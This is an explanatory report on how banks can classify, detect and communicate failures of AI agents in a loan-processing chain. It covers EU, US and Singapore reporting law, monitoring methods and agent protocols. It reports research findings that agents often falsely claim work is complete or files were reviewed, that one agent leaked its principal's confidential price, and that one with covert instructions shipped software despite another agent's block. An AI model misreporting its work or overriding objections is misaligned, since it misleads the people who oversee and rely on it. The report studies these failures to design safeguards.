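An applicant who is refused credit may be entitled to an explanation. From 20 November 2026, under the new Consumer Credit Directive, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment and for a person to review it. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles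 actually applied to the person's data.

Secrecy takes priority, but it covers only the suspicion of money laundering. Under the current money-laundering directive, member states must restrict people's access to their data where access would undermine money-laundering checks. A new regulation, which applies from July 2027, is more explicit. Customers will be able to get an explanation of decisions that banks reach with automated money-laundering checks, and to challenge those decisions, except in relation to a report of suspicion. The applicant can still ask how the bank assessed their creditworthiness.

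The law does not fully resolve how the bank should explain such a refusal. The bank cannot truthfully blame the applicant's credit score if the score was good. But if ordinary refusals come with detailed reasons and this one does not, the applicant may guess what happened. Using standard wording in every first letter would help, though the missing reasons could become apparent again if the applicant asks for more detail. The bank should at least keep the screening result from the customer-letter agent so that the agent cannot reveal it. Corrections need the same care, because a message that a clearance has been withdrawn could warn the applicant if it reached their personal agent.

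### Reporting early and reporting accurately

On Monday afternoon, the bank does not know whether anyone at the other bank opened the files. Waiting for an answer would make its report more accurate but might make it late. The three laws allow reports in stages. The GDPR lets controllers provide information in phases. DORA requires a first notification before the full analysis, and a bank can later reclassify the incident as not major. The AI Act allows an incomplete first report.

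Mondaq's *Data Breach Notification* describes a draft form that the European Data Protection Board adopted in June 2026. The form lets organisations mark disclosure of exposed data as confirmed, likely, reasonably ruled out or not yet possible to assess. On Monday the bank could choose the last option and update it later. Under the board's existing guidance, organisations face no penalty for reporting an event that turns out not to be a breach. When in doubt, the bank should therefore report early, state what it doesn't know and correct the report afterwards.

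The start of the deadline can be uncertain. Under the board's guidance, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and it may investigate briefly to find out. None of the three laws specifies whether the bank becomes aware when an agent raises an alert at 03:00 or when an employee reads it at 09:00. A cautious bank would count from the alert, especially if the agent's alerts are usually right.

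Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. DORA requires banks to restore their services quickly. If a fault fell under both laws, the bank could save the faulty version and its logs, inform the authority, and then return to an earlier version.

### The United States and Singapore

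American rules vary by sector. Under the health-privacy law HIPAA, a hospital whose agent exposed 3,000 patients' records would have to notify the patients and the federal health department without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. For breaches that affect fewer than 500 people, the hospital can report to the department once a year. HIPAA gives the hospital far more time to inform the authority than the GDPR does.

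The model-risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued in 2011 covered how American banks should validate and monitor their models, and set no deadline for reporting a failure. A separate rule, adopted in 2021, gives banks 36 hours to notify their regulator after determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. It also directly requires suppliers to tell affected banks as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts covered services for four hours or more. A five-hour outage like Monday's could therefore legally require an American vendor to warn the bank, whereas DORA leaves much of this to the contract.

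In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents. It recommends limiting what agents can do, keeping people accountable for them, and testing and monitoring them. The framework is voluntary and sets no legal deadline for reporting incidents, so any deadlines come from the country's general rules. Banks must inform the financial regulator within one hour of discovering a severe system failure. Organisations must notify the data protection authority within three days of assessing a data breach as notifiable, which includes any breach that affects at least 500 people.

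### Why "severity: high" has no single legal meaning

If the screening agent labelled Monday's fault "severity: high", the bank would still not know whom to notify, because a failure can be serious under one law and irrelevant under another. Notification under the GDPR depends on the risk to the people whose data were exposed. Under DORA it depends on the effects on the bank's services, customers and finances, and under the AI Act it depends on whether certain kinds of system caused certain kinds of harm.

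| Failure | GDPR | DORA | AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screening agent exposes 3,000 files and blocks payments for five hours | Report | Report | No report |
| The document-reading agent sends one payslip to the wrong customer | Report, unless a risk is unlikely | Probably no report | No report |
| The payment agent stops for five hours without exposing data | Probably no report | Report if the incident crosses a second threshold | No report |
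| The scoring agent unlawfully disadvantages a group while every system runs normally | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report |

An engineer might rate the last failure as low severity because nothing has broken. Legal duties can also differ for the same kind of failure. A one-hour outage would not have crossed DORA's two-hour threshold, and the Council's proposal could remove the duty to notify the data protection authority of a breach that must now be reported.

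The bank therefore needs facts from its agents more than a severity rating. It has to know what data the failure exposed, how many people it affected, which service stopped and for how long, which agent and version were involved, and when each organisation found out. The bank can then apply each law's test to the same facts, and reapply it when the facts or the law change.

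## Detecting that an agent has failed

The bank can't classify or report a failure until someone notices it. Staff noticed Monday's outage within half an hour because loan payments had visibly stopped. The exposure of applicants' files left no trace in the bank's own systems, so the bank learned of it only when the vendor called.

The table lists ways to detect failures, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with examples from the loan chain.

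| Method | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats and timeouts | The screening agent stops returning results | The screening agent promptly clears the wrong person |
| Format and range checks | The income field is empty or shows €420,000 a month | The income field shows €4,200 instead of €2,400 |
| Comparison with source records | The payslip field shows €4,200, but the account receives €2,400 a month | A forged account statement supports a forged payslip |
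| Patterns in message flow | The approval letter goes out before the screening result arrives | A wrong income passes through every step in the right order |
| Model judges | The reasons in a refusal letter do not fit the decision | The judge makes the same mistake as the agent |
| The agent's own confidence or admission | The agent marks a blurred scan as doubtful | The agent is confident and wrong |

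### Heartbeats and timeouts

A heartbeat is a short message that an agent's software sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If several in a row fail to arrive, a monitoring program raises an alarm. A timeout applies the same idea to one task. If no result arrives within a set time, the orchestrator treats the request as failed. Neither needs a language model, so both use very little computing power.

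*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes failure detectors by two properties. A detector has strong completeness if every working process eventually and permanently suspects every process that has crashed. It has strong accuracy if it never suspects a process that has not crashed. Neither property is enough alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no program can distinguish a crashed process from a slow one, so no timeout guarantees both. Chandra and Toueg proved that processes can still reach agreement with a detector that makes mistakes, provided that most of them keep running and that, after some point, none of them suspects one particular working process.

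The bank faces the same tradeoff when it sets a timeout. Suppose the screening agent usually answers in 20 seconds but needs more than two minutes for one application in 100 (invented figures). A two-minute timeout would raise a false alarm for 1% of applications. A ten-minute timeout would raise fewer, but the bank would take longer to notice an outage. The choice is harder with agents than with ordinary programs, because the same agent may finish one case in three steps and need 40 for the next.

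A heartbeat also has to test whether the agent is doing its work. The vendor's server may have kept sending heartbeats that Monday while the agent returned nothing. Sending the agent a test application with a known answer every five minutes would have revealed the outage within about five minutes, and could also reveal an agent that answers quickly but wrongly.

The orchestrator must then treat a missing result as missing. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents often submitted their work before receiving an expected reply from another agent, and that this became more common as teams grew. In one legal task, the lead agent filed a memorandum without the assessment from the specialist that held the expert report, because the specialist sent it too late to be delivered. The lead agent could not tell from the messaging tools whether another agent was busy or the workflow was deadlocked.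 In the loan chain, the equivalent mistake would be to pay out the loan because the screening agent had not objected.

### Format, range and source checks

A format check confirms that the required fields are present and have the right form, and a range check rejects implausible values. *MASLab* (2025) analysed failures of AgentVerse, a framework for teams of agents, running on a small model. Format errors accounted for 53% of failures on a set of exam questions and 57% on mathematics problems, but only about a fifth on difficult science questions. In the other failures, the answer had the right form but was wrong. Newer models follow formats more reliably, so format checks probably catch a smaller share of failures today.

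Fixed rules can also compare one handoff with the next. *Maat* (2026) describes rules that check whether required fields are complete and whether names and other entities stay the same as work passes between agents. A consistency rule would stop a letter that is addressed to one applicant but gives another applicant's decision. *Maat* matches its rules to known kinds of failure only conceptually, so the matching does not show how many real failures the rules would catch.

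The misread income passes every check on form, because €4,200 is an ordinary salary. To catch it, the bank has to compare the field with the salary payments on the applicant's account statement. The comparison needs some leeway for bonuses and unpaid leave. It also needs a record that does not depend on the agent under test, because the scoring agent will find no discrepancy between two fields that come from the same misreading by the document-reading agent. Statements sent directly by the applicant's own bank are better evidence than copies from the applicant's agent.

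Checking source records is just as important after an action. In an example from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return a product to an online shop. It received a forged message that the request had succeeded and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. To avoid the same mistake, the bank should count a loan as paid only once its ledger shows the transfer. Checking the ledger also prevents a second payment if the acknowledgement of the first was lost.

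### Patterns in the flow of messages

A program can detect some failures from who sent what to whom, without understanding the messages. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that draws a graph while agents work. Some nodes represent periods when an agent is active, and others represent tasks or messages. The graph records whether an agent used, postponed, forwarded or discarded each item it received.

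The program looks for seven patterns:

- an agent submits the final result while work remains open;
- all work is finished, but no agent submits a result;
- a message has no recipient;
- work remains, but no agent is active;
- agents keep forwarding a task without doing it;
- one agent receives pieces of work that have no common origin;
- several agents solve the same subtask.

It checks each new message before delivery. If it finds one of the patterns, it adds a warning to the message, redirects the message or creates a new one. Detecting the second, third and fourth patterns requires a time limit, which involves the same tradeoff as any other timeout.

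The researchers tested the program on artificial tasks that agents could split among themselves, with ten runs per setting. They measured error as the share of work left undone or done twice. For six equally capable agents with a light load, error fell from 0.10 to 0.017, but results varied so much between runs that chance could explain the drop. With twice the load, error fell only from 0.85 to 0.775. Runs also took longer in most settings, by up to 58%, partly because the agents kept working on problems they would otherwise have left unresolved.

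The method suits agents that choose whom to ask. A loan chain has a fixed order, so the orchestrator can instead enforce a simple rule, such as holding the letter until both the score and the screening result have arrived.

### Why most alerts can be false

Every check also flags some correct work, and if errors are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real errors caught. Suppose a hypothetical agent processes 10,000 items and gets 1% of them wrong. A check that catches 90% of the wrong items and flags 5% of the correct ones would catch 90 errors and raise 495 false alarms.

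real alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

The check raises 585 alerts, of which only 90, or 15%, are real. It misses 10 errors.

| Situation | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| The check flags 1% of sound items instead of 5% | 189 | 90 | 48% | 10 |
| The agent gets 0.1% wrong instead of 1% | 509 | 9 | 2% | 1 |
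| A second, independent check with the same rates reviews each alert | 106 | 81 | 77% | 19 |

Reducing false flags helps far more than catching the last few errors. A check that caught all 100 wrong items but still flagged 5% of sound ones would raise the share of alerts that are real errors to only 17%. When an agent is more accurate, each alert is also less likely to be a real error. If the payment agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong, staff would review more than 50 alerts for every real error and might start dismissing alerts.

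A second check removes most false alarms but misses nine more errors. It removes fewer false alarms if both checks tend to flag the same correct items, as two checks that use similar models might.

Whether 585 alerts are too many depends on what the errors cost. If each review costs €5, the bank pays €2,925 in total, or €32.50 for each error it finds. That is worth paying to catch a misread income that does €1,000 of lasting harm, but not to catch a misspelled employer name.

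### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that checks whether another agent's work is sound. It can assess things that no fixed rule covers, such as whether the explanation in a refusal letter makes sense. Each judgement requires another model call, which is more expensive when the record of work is long.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, and uses OpenAI's o1 model to label failures in recorded runs. When its instructions included worked examples, o1 found 77% of the failures that human experts had found, and 83% of its labels were correct. Without the examples, it found 62% of the failures, and 68% of its labels were correct.

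The 83% would be lower in a workflow with few errors. The published figures, including the judge's overall accuracy of 94%, imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 3% of the cases where experts saw no failure. If it had the same error rates in a workflow where only 1% of cases were failures, only about a fifth of its flags would be right.

Clear instructions can make a judge much more accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that splits an agent's report into separate claims and checks each against the log of what the agent did. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model with the same logs scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector's list of things to look for came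 from the same collection of coding conversations as the test reports, so the detector may do worse on loan files.

Judges can also check the wrong thing. Cemri and colleagues found that many agents assigned to verify work made only superficial checks, even when told to be thorough. In one case, a team of agents confirmed that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall aim, the team's success rate rose by 15.6%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs of three other models and found that incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other kind of failure. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

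In the tests for *DIG to Heal*, a model judge that reviewed the work at intervals sometimes intervened too late and made the result worse. The bank should therefore have a judge check the customer letter against the decision and the permitted reasons before the letter goes out.

### An agent's confidence in its own work

The bank can also ask the agent how confident it is. The question costs little, but it has to refer to the right thing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence by the outcome of the whole task:

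confidence at step t ≈ probability that the whole task succeeds, given everything up to step t

The definition does not depend on whether the current step is correct, because a long task usually has many valid paths and more than one next step may be acceptable.

An agent's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right. To help find failures, confidence must also be lower for the cases the agent gets wrong. If the document-reading agent is right 99% of the time and always gives its confidence as 99%, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which applications it got wrong.

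Agents judge their own success poorly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of tasks predicted a 77% chance of success. Asking agents to look for bugs, rather than whether the work was correct, produced the best-calibrated estimates. Agents' estimates before starting also tended to separate successes from failures better than their estimates after reviewing the finished work, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

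In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. With all three methods of asking for it, the agents' confidence predicted failure poorly until they were almost finished. This is a serious weakness when an early step is irreversible, because a payment agent may have sent €15,000 before any doubt appears.

A separate program may predict failure better than the agent itself. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trained a simple model on signals from an agent's entire run, including how its confidence changed. The model outperformed the methods it was compared with on eight benchmarks. Training such a model requires past runs with known outcomes. The bank can get these for document reading by having staff check a sample, but the outcome of a credit score takes years to appear.

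### How truthfully agents report their work

An agent may fail to do part of a task and still report it as done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 models by having them review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. It compared each agent's final report with the log of what that agent had opened. The files were short enough for every model to read in full.

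In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It ended 53% of these incomplete runs by explicitly claiming it had reviewed everything, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. These two kinds of misleading report were least common for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 59% of its incomplete runs, and most common for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at 96%.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but such an admission can still be valuable because readers then know that someone has to check the files again.

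Adding more agents did not solve the problem. Six of the models opened more files when the researchers required them to delegate parts of the review to subagents. But in reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of reports were misleading, depending on the model. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by rewarding a model for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. According to Smyth and colleagues, the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

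These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that reads three documents for a loan has less reason to skip any. But false reports are common in ordinary work too. Yang, He and colleagues found that 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported. They also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. In 69% of the disputed claims, the agent had overstated its success, and dealing with a problem took the user another 4.3 messages on average. Because every case began with a challenge, the study does not show how often agents admit mistakes unprompted.

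Most of this evidence concerns software, where programs can check much of the work. Reid and colleagues contrast software with law, where verification needs a qualified person. False reports about a legal or credit assessment may therefore take longer to detect.

The word "completed" can also be ambiguous. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks* reports that, when researchers interfered with websites to make tasks harder, four of six text-based agents declared almost every run finished, although between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some agents in physical tasks reported success without having made any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or reported success as their default way to stop. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents falsely reported completion more often after researchers took away their tools and gave responsibility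 for the task to someone else. These agents may have meant only that they had nothing left to do.

The bank can avoid this ambiguity by recording "stopped" and "finished" separately, and by requiring evidence before a task is recorded as "finished". For a payment, the evidence could be a transaction number that the orchestrator looks up in the ledger. A good report of failure is equally specific. In one run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent reported that it had failed to complete a manufacturing order. It explained which records had changed, confirmed that the stock was still zero and asked for permission before attempting a repair.

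### Whether agents check one another

An agent could catch false information by checking what it receives. MAST describes how this checking fails among agents that serve one principal. A2-Failures, a taxonomy that Shekkizhar and colleagues published in October 2026, covers agents with separate principals.

| | MAST | A2-Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1,642 runs of seven agent frameworks | More than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios |
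| Connection between agents | A shared orchestrator and workspace | Messages only |
| Models | Mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generations | Claude 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 |
| Kinds of failure | 14 | 20 |
| Categories | System design (44% of failures found), misalignment between agents (32%), task verification (24%) | Discovery and delegation, grounding and consistency, verification, conduct and fidelity |

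A2-Failures, a study by researchers mostly at Salesforce, gave each agent a separate computing environment with its own documents, tools, credentials and private instructions. No agent could complete its task alone. The agents shared a goal in some scenarios, such as legal work, and had conflicting interests in others, such as contract negotiations. The researchers recorded what each agent did, whether the final work was correct and whether each agent had served its own principal.

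The four categories follow the course of an exchange. Discovery and delegation failures occur when an agent does not find or use what another can offer. Grounding and consistency failures occur when agents act on mistaken beliefs about what the other side holds, or file records that contradict each other. In verification failures, an agent relies on an unchecked claim or ignores a problem it has found. Conduct and fidelity failures include leaking a principal's secrets and colluding against the rules.

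Seven of the 20 kinds of failure have no counterpart in MAST, including contradictory records filed by two parties. All four kinds of verification failure have counterparts there, so agents fail to check each other's work even when one organisation owns them all. Separate ownership makes this more dangerous, because another firm's false claim may be deliberate and the evidence may be in records the receiving agent cannot see.

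Some agents repeated calculations, but none checked a factual claim at its source without being prompted, so false claims could spread. In one case, one of an agent's tools was blocked, and the agent wrongly concluded that it had no internet access. Its teammates accepted this and stopped trying. In another run, a lead agent claimed that four news outlets agreed. The claim was true, but the agent had opened none of them.

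Agents often noticed a contradiction and still failed. In one scenario, a shopping agent needed eight tents. The seller's agent said only two were available, and the shopping agent replied that public warehouse records suggested otherwise. When the seller's agent refused to give stock figures, the shopping agent abandoned the purchase, although the warehouse had 40 tents. In another scenario, an agent holding a buyer's money noticed that the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers. It accepted the seller's claim about the delivery address and kept the money on hold, although the seller's own record showed a different postcode and the buyer was due a refund. In a software task, one agent shipped a release despite another agent's explicit message to block it.

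Checks worked when the rules of the task required them. In one handoff of a trained model, an automatic test compared the submitted file with a reference and rejected the file. The agents corrected it, and it passed in later rounds. The bank should therefore make the income comparison a condition of the handoff instead of relying on the scoring agent to do it unprompted. If the comparison fails, the orchestrator should hold the application, since an agent that notes the mismatch may still score it.

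Automated tools did much of the sorting and may have missed a few checks, so agents may verify claims rarely rather than never. Each model also ran in a harness suited to it, which is the software that runs the agent's loop and gives it tools. The Claude models, for example, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The study therefore can't show whether a behaviour comes from the model or the harness.

### Matching detection to the stakes

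The bank cannot run every check at every step. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends focusing on the actions that could do the most harm. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or calls in a person. The need for this monitoring depends on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could reverse it, and what the agent can do with its tools and memory. Because no single check catches everything, the organisation recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

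It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which are already expensive, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. The organisation bases its case largely on experience in safety-critical industries and calls for more research on how to design and evaluate monitors for agents.

In the loan chain, the reversibility of a failure distinguishes the agents better than its seriousness, because almost every agent has access to sensitive financial data, which Partnership on AI counts as high-stakes. The bank should check payments and letters before they go out, even if that delays them slightly. For the applicant's income, a quick comparison with the account statement at the handoff to the scoring agent is enough.

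The bank can run more expensive checks on a sample of applications. If a model judge reviews one in ten, the bank can estimate the document-reading agent's error rate and notice when it rises above 1.9%. But the judge would, on average, miss at least nine in ten misread applications, so sampling cannot replace the check before payment. Limiting an agent's tools reduces both the damage it can do and the amount the bank has to monitor.

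## Reporting an error to another agent

Once a check finds an error, every agent that relied on the wrong result has to learn about it. In another invented fault in the loan chain, the vendor's copy of the EU sanctions list stops updating on Tuesday, and the EU adds new names on Wednesday at 09:00. The screening agent keeps using the old list until the vendor notices on Friday at 15:00. By then the agent has cleared 212 of the bank's applicants. EU sanctions law forbids the bank from making money available to anyone on the list, so lending to one of these applicants could be illegal.

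Nobody has shown that any of the 212 results is wrong, and quite possibly none of the applicants is on the new list. The vendor has to report that the results are unreliable, which is harder to express than a failed check.

### What the receiver needs to know

| Item | In the report on the outdated list | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The agent checked applicants against Tuesday's list | The bank may think that the applicants themselves are suspicious |
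| Evidence | The list's date, the time of each check and the agent's version | The bank has to believe the vendor or repeat the work |
| What it affects | 212 application numbers | The bank holds every loan, or none |
| Whether it can be undone, and until when | The vendor can screen all 212 again by 16:00 | The bank may cancel sound loans because it does not know that new results are an hour away |
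| Who may act | The bank can hold payments; only the vendor can issue new clearances | Each waits for the other |
| What may not be passed on | Possible matches go only to the bank's compliance staff | A message could warn a suspect |

The vendor can supply only part of this because it does not know which loans the bank has already paid. The bank has to add that 62 are still unpaid and that the next transfers go out at 17:00. The report should therefore identify the affected results precisely and leave the receiver to work out the consequences.

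A good report also states the limits of its evidence. In a legal task that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, a specialist agent began its answer by warning that it had only one email, and named five other items it did not have. The lead agent could then tell which questions remained open.

Agents are less careful about what they should withhold. In a lease negotiation from the same study, a seller's agent confirmed the agreed terms and added its own analysis, including the lowest price its principal would have accepted. Its instructions prohibited sharing this information, which was unnecessary for confirming the terms. An error report carries the same risk, because the easiest way to supply evidence is to attach the whole file.

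The important facts must also be in the fields that programs read. In a simulated security incident, a lead agent had isolated one server, but an analyst agent worked out that the attacker had used another. The analyst objected and named the right server in its written account, but it entered the lead's choice in the field for the isolated server without marking it as wrong. A program that read only this field would have found no disagreement.

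### An older set of messages for failure

Software agents had standard messages for failure long before language models. In 2002, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published a library of message types, including three for reporting that something went wrong. An agent sends "refuse" to decline a request and give a reason, "failure" to report that it tried and did not succeed, and "not-understood" to report that it could not interpret what the other agent sent.

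After a refusal, the requesting agent can ask another agent. After a failure, it has to find out whether the attempt left anything half done. If the other agent did not understand, the requesting agent should rephrase the request. FIPA also had a "disconfirm" message, which tells the receiver that something it probably believes is false. The vendor needs such a message on Friday to correct the belief that the screening used a current list.

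| Meaning | FIPA | Agent2Agent protocol | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will not do it | Refuse | Task state "rejected" | Tool result with an error flag; the text gives the reason |
| I tried and did not succeed | Failure | Task state "failed" | Tool result with an error flag; the text gives the reason |
| I could not interpret the request | Not-understood | An error code, such as one for unsupported content | Usually a protocol error |
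| Something you believe is false | Disconfirm | No dedicated message | No dedicated message |

The reason given in a FIPA refusal was useful only if both agents shared a vocabulary for the subject. FIPA also defined its messages partly by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which a receiver cannot inspect.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol can express

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another, which may belong to a different organisation. The sender cannot see the receiving agent's inner workings. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the sender sees a task number, the states the task passes through, and a card describing the receiving agent.

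A task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause because the agent needs more input or authorisation. A separate set of error codes covers requests that the agent cannot handle. AGNTCY's *a2a-lf 0.2.4*, a library of definitions for the protocol, lists nine, including codes for an unknown task, an unsupported version and an invalid response. All nine concern the exchange itself, not mistakes in the work.

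In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a message has fields for the task it belongs to and for earlier tasks it refers to, but none for evidence, severity or a deadline. The sender can include these in the message as free text, structured data or an open set of labels. The receiver will understand the labels only if the two organisations have agreed on them.

Errors are particularly awkward to correct once a task has finished. A2A Protocol's *life of a task* explains that a finished task cannot restart, so that others can rely on its recorded state and results. This makes sense for record-keeping, but the 212 screening tasks will stay "completed" however often the bank looks them up. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a finished task also accepts no further messages, its stream of live updates closes, and the agent doesn't have to keep the bank's notification settings.

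The vendor's agent therefore has to open a new exchange that refers to the old tasks, and the bank must run an agent or program that accepts incoming A2A requests. If the bank only sends tasks, the vendor has no A2A address for the correction and may send the warning by email instead. If the vendor hears nothing and resends the correction, the bank's agent may process it twice, because the specification allows agents to detect duplicates but does not require them to.

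### What the Model Context Protocol can express

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as databases. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request is faulty, for example because the tool does not exist, or that the server has failed. A tool execution error means that the tool received a usable request but could not carry it out, for example because a date was in the past.

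The software around a model should show it tool errors so that it can correct itself, but need not show it protocol errors. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, even describes a protocol error as one that the model never sees. An earlier version of the protocol's rules classed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool errors. According to Model Context Protocol, developers implemented this inconsistently, so the same mistyped date could reach the model in one product and not in another. The current version counts invalid input as a tool error.

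In the Model Context Protocol, a failed tool call still returns a result of type "complete", which the protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines as meaning that the request completed successfully. A separate error flag shows whether the tool failed, and the reason for the failure is usually given in free text. A program that reads only the result type will record a failed call as a success.

MCP lets a tool's developer make results more precise by publishing a schema, a formal list of the fields that the tool returns. The tool's structured results must then conform to it. If the vendor made the date of the sanctions list a required field, a simple program could reject a result from a list that was three days old.

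### How "completed" loses its meaning

On Thursday, the screening agent checks one applicant, and three agents and a tool record the result in turn.

| Agent or tool | What it records | What is true | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | "Complete", no error | The search ran | The date of the list |
| Screening agent | "Completed", no match | The agent carried out its procedure | Whether the list was current |
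| Payment agent | "Cleared" | The screening returned no match | Who checked, when, and against which list |
| Customer-letter agent | "Checks finished" | Every check returned a result | Any sign that one result might be unreliable |

The search tool correctly recorded its call as "completed", because it only had to search the list it was given. The screening agent, however, had to check the applicant against the list in force, so its task is not complete, although it has no reason to suspect this. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the completed state as finished successfully, while another Google Cloud reference defines it only as finished. Developers following different definitions could disagree about whether "completed" means the result is reliable.

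The bank's orchestrator loses most of the remaining meaning when it changes "no match", which is a search result, to "cleared", which is permission to pay. A date would have revealed the problem, but the payment agent's record has no field for one.

On Friday the correction has to follow the same route. If the payment agent recognises only "cleared" and "blocked", it has no value for a withdrawn clearance. The loan goes out at 17:00 if the value is "cleared", and if it is "blocked" the letter agent may send a refusal to somebody who has done nothing wrong. The bank needs a third value for a clearance that the vendor has withdrawn before reaching a new result, and each agent needs a rule for it. The payment agent should wait, and the letter agent should send nothing.

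### Delivering a warning and giving it force

A clear warning may not change what the other agent does. In an example from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a software release required a security agent's approval. The security agent asked whether the release contained a particular malicious package. The release agent, which had private instructions to cover up the problem, refused to say. The security agent replied "BLOCK" and gave its reasons, chiefly that it could not rule the package out without the file. The release agent shipped the software anyway, and the run still received an outcome score of 0.88 out of 1.

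The security agent's warning arrived and was specific and correct, but the agent could only record its objection. The release agent alone controlled what was shipped. The task's rules required both agents to agree, but no program enforced this.

A better channel would not have helped. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced A2A with a direct relay of messages, outcomes did not change systematically, though the study does not rule out small effects. Outcomes varied with message length and the number of agents. The researchers propose that protocols carry structured fields for an agent's capabilities, the origin of information and limits on disclosure, but these fields alone would not have stopped the release agent either.

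Information can also reach an intermediary but not the agent that needs it. In a customer-service task, a legal agent approved a discount on condition that price protection lasted no more than 12 months. The coordinating agent received the approval but never passed it to the agent that recorded the decision. An acknowledgement from the coordinator would have confirmed only that the coordinator had received the approval.

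A warning is effective if the next step cannot go ahead despite it. The bank could have an ordinary program check the clearance immediately before each transfer and block the payment unless the clearance is still valid. The vendor could then stop the 62 unpaid loans by withdrawing their clearances, however the payment agent interpreted its message. The payment agent must not be able to create or restore clearances itself. In one of the study's successful runs, an engineering agent waited for a governance agent's sign-off and refused to write the sign-off file itself, because a sign-off is worthless if it comes from whoever needs it. The bank should enforce this restriction rather than rely on the payment agent to show the same restraint.

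If warnings stop work automatically, false ones will stop sound work. In the earlier example of a check on 10,000 items, 495 of 585 alerts were false. If each alert had automatically refused a loan, the check would have done more harm than the errors it was meant to catch. It is safer for a warning to trigger a hold, which is easy to lift, and for a refusal to require further evidence. What a warning can stop should also depend on who sends it. The vendor's agent should be able to suspend its own clearances but not the bank's credit decisions, and a message from an unknown applicant's agent should not be able to stop anyone else's loan.

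### Three ways to make error reports compatible

**A universal list of error codes** would give every failure a number with the same meaning everywhere. Two agents that had never interacted could then understand each other, and organisations could count failures consistently. This works well for technical faults, such as an unsupported version.

The same error number can mean different things in different systems. A2A and MCP both build on JSON-RPC, a simple format for requests and replies that leaves a range of error numbers for each implementation to define. In A2A, −32002 means that a task cannot be cancelled. In MCP, it used to mean that a resource did not exist, and clients should still accept this older use. KubeMQ's *Error Handling*, a manual for a commercial A2A gateway, gives an agent that the gateway could not find as its example for the same number. The gateway also sends its errors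 inside a web response marked 200, the code for success.

The larger difficulty is that the meaning of an error code has to be defined before anyone knows how the result will be used. An outdated sanctions list may be harmless in a training exercise but may lead to a breach of sanctions law when it is used to check a payment. A set of codes detailed enough to distinguish these cases would be very long and soon out of date, while with a short set an agent would report both as "invalid data".

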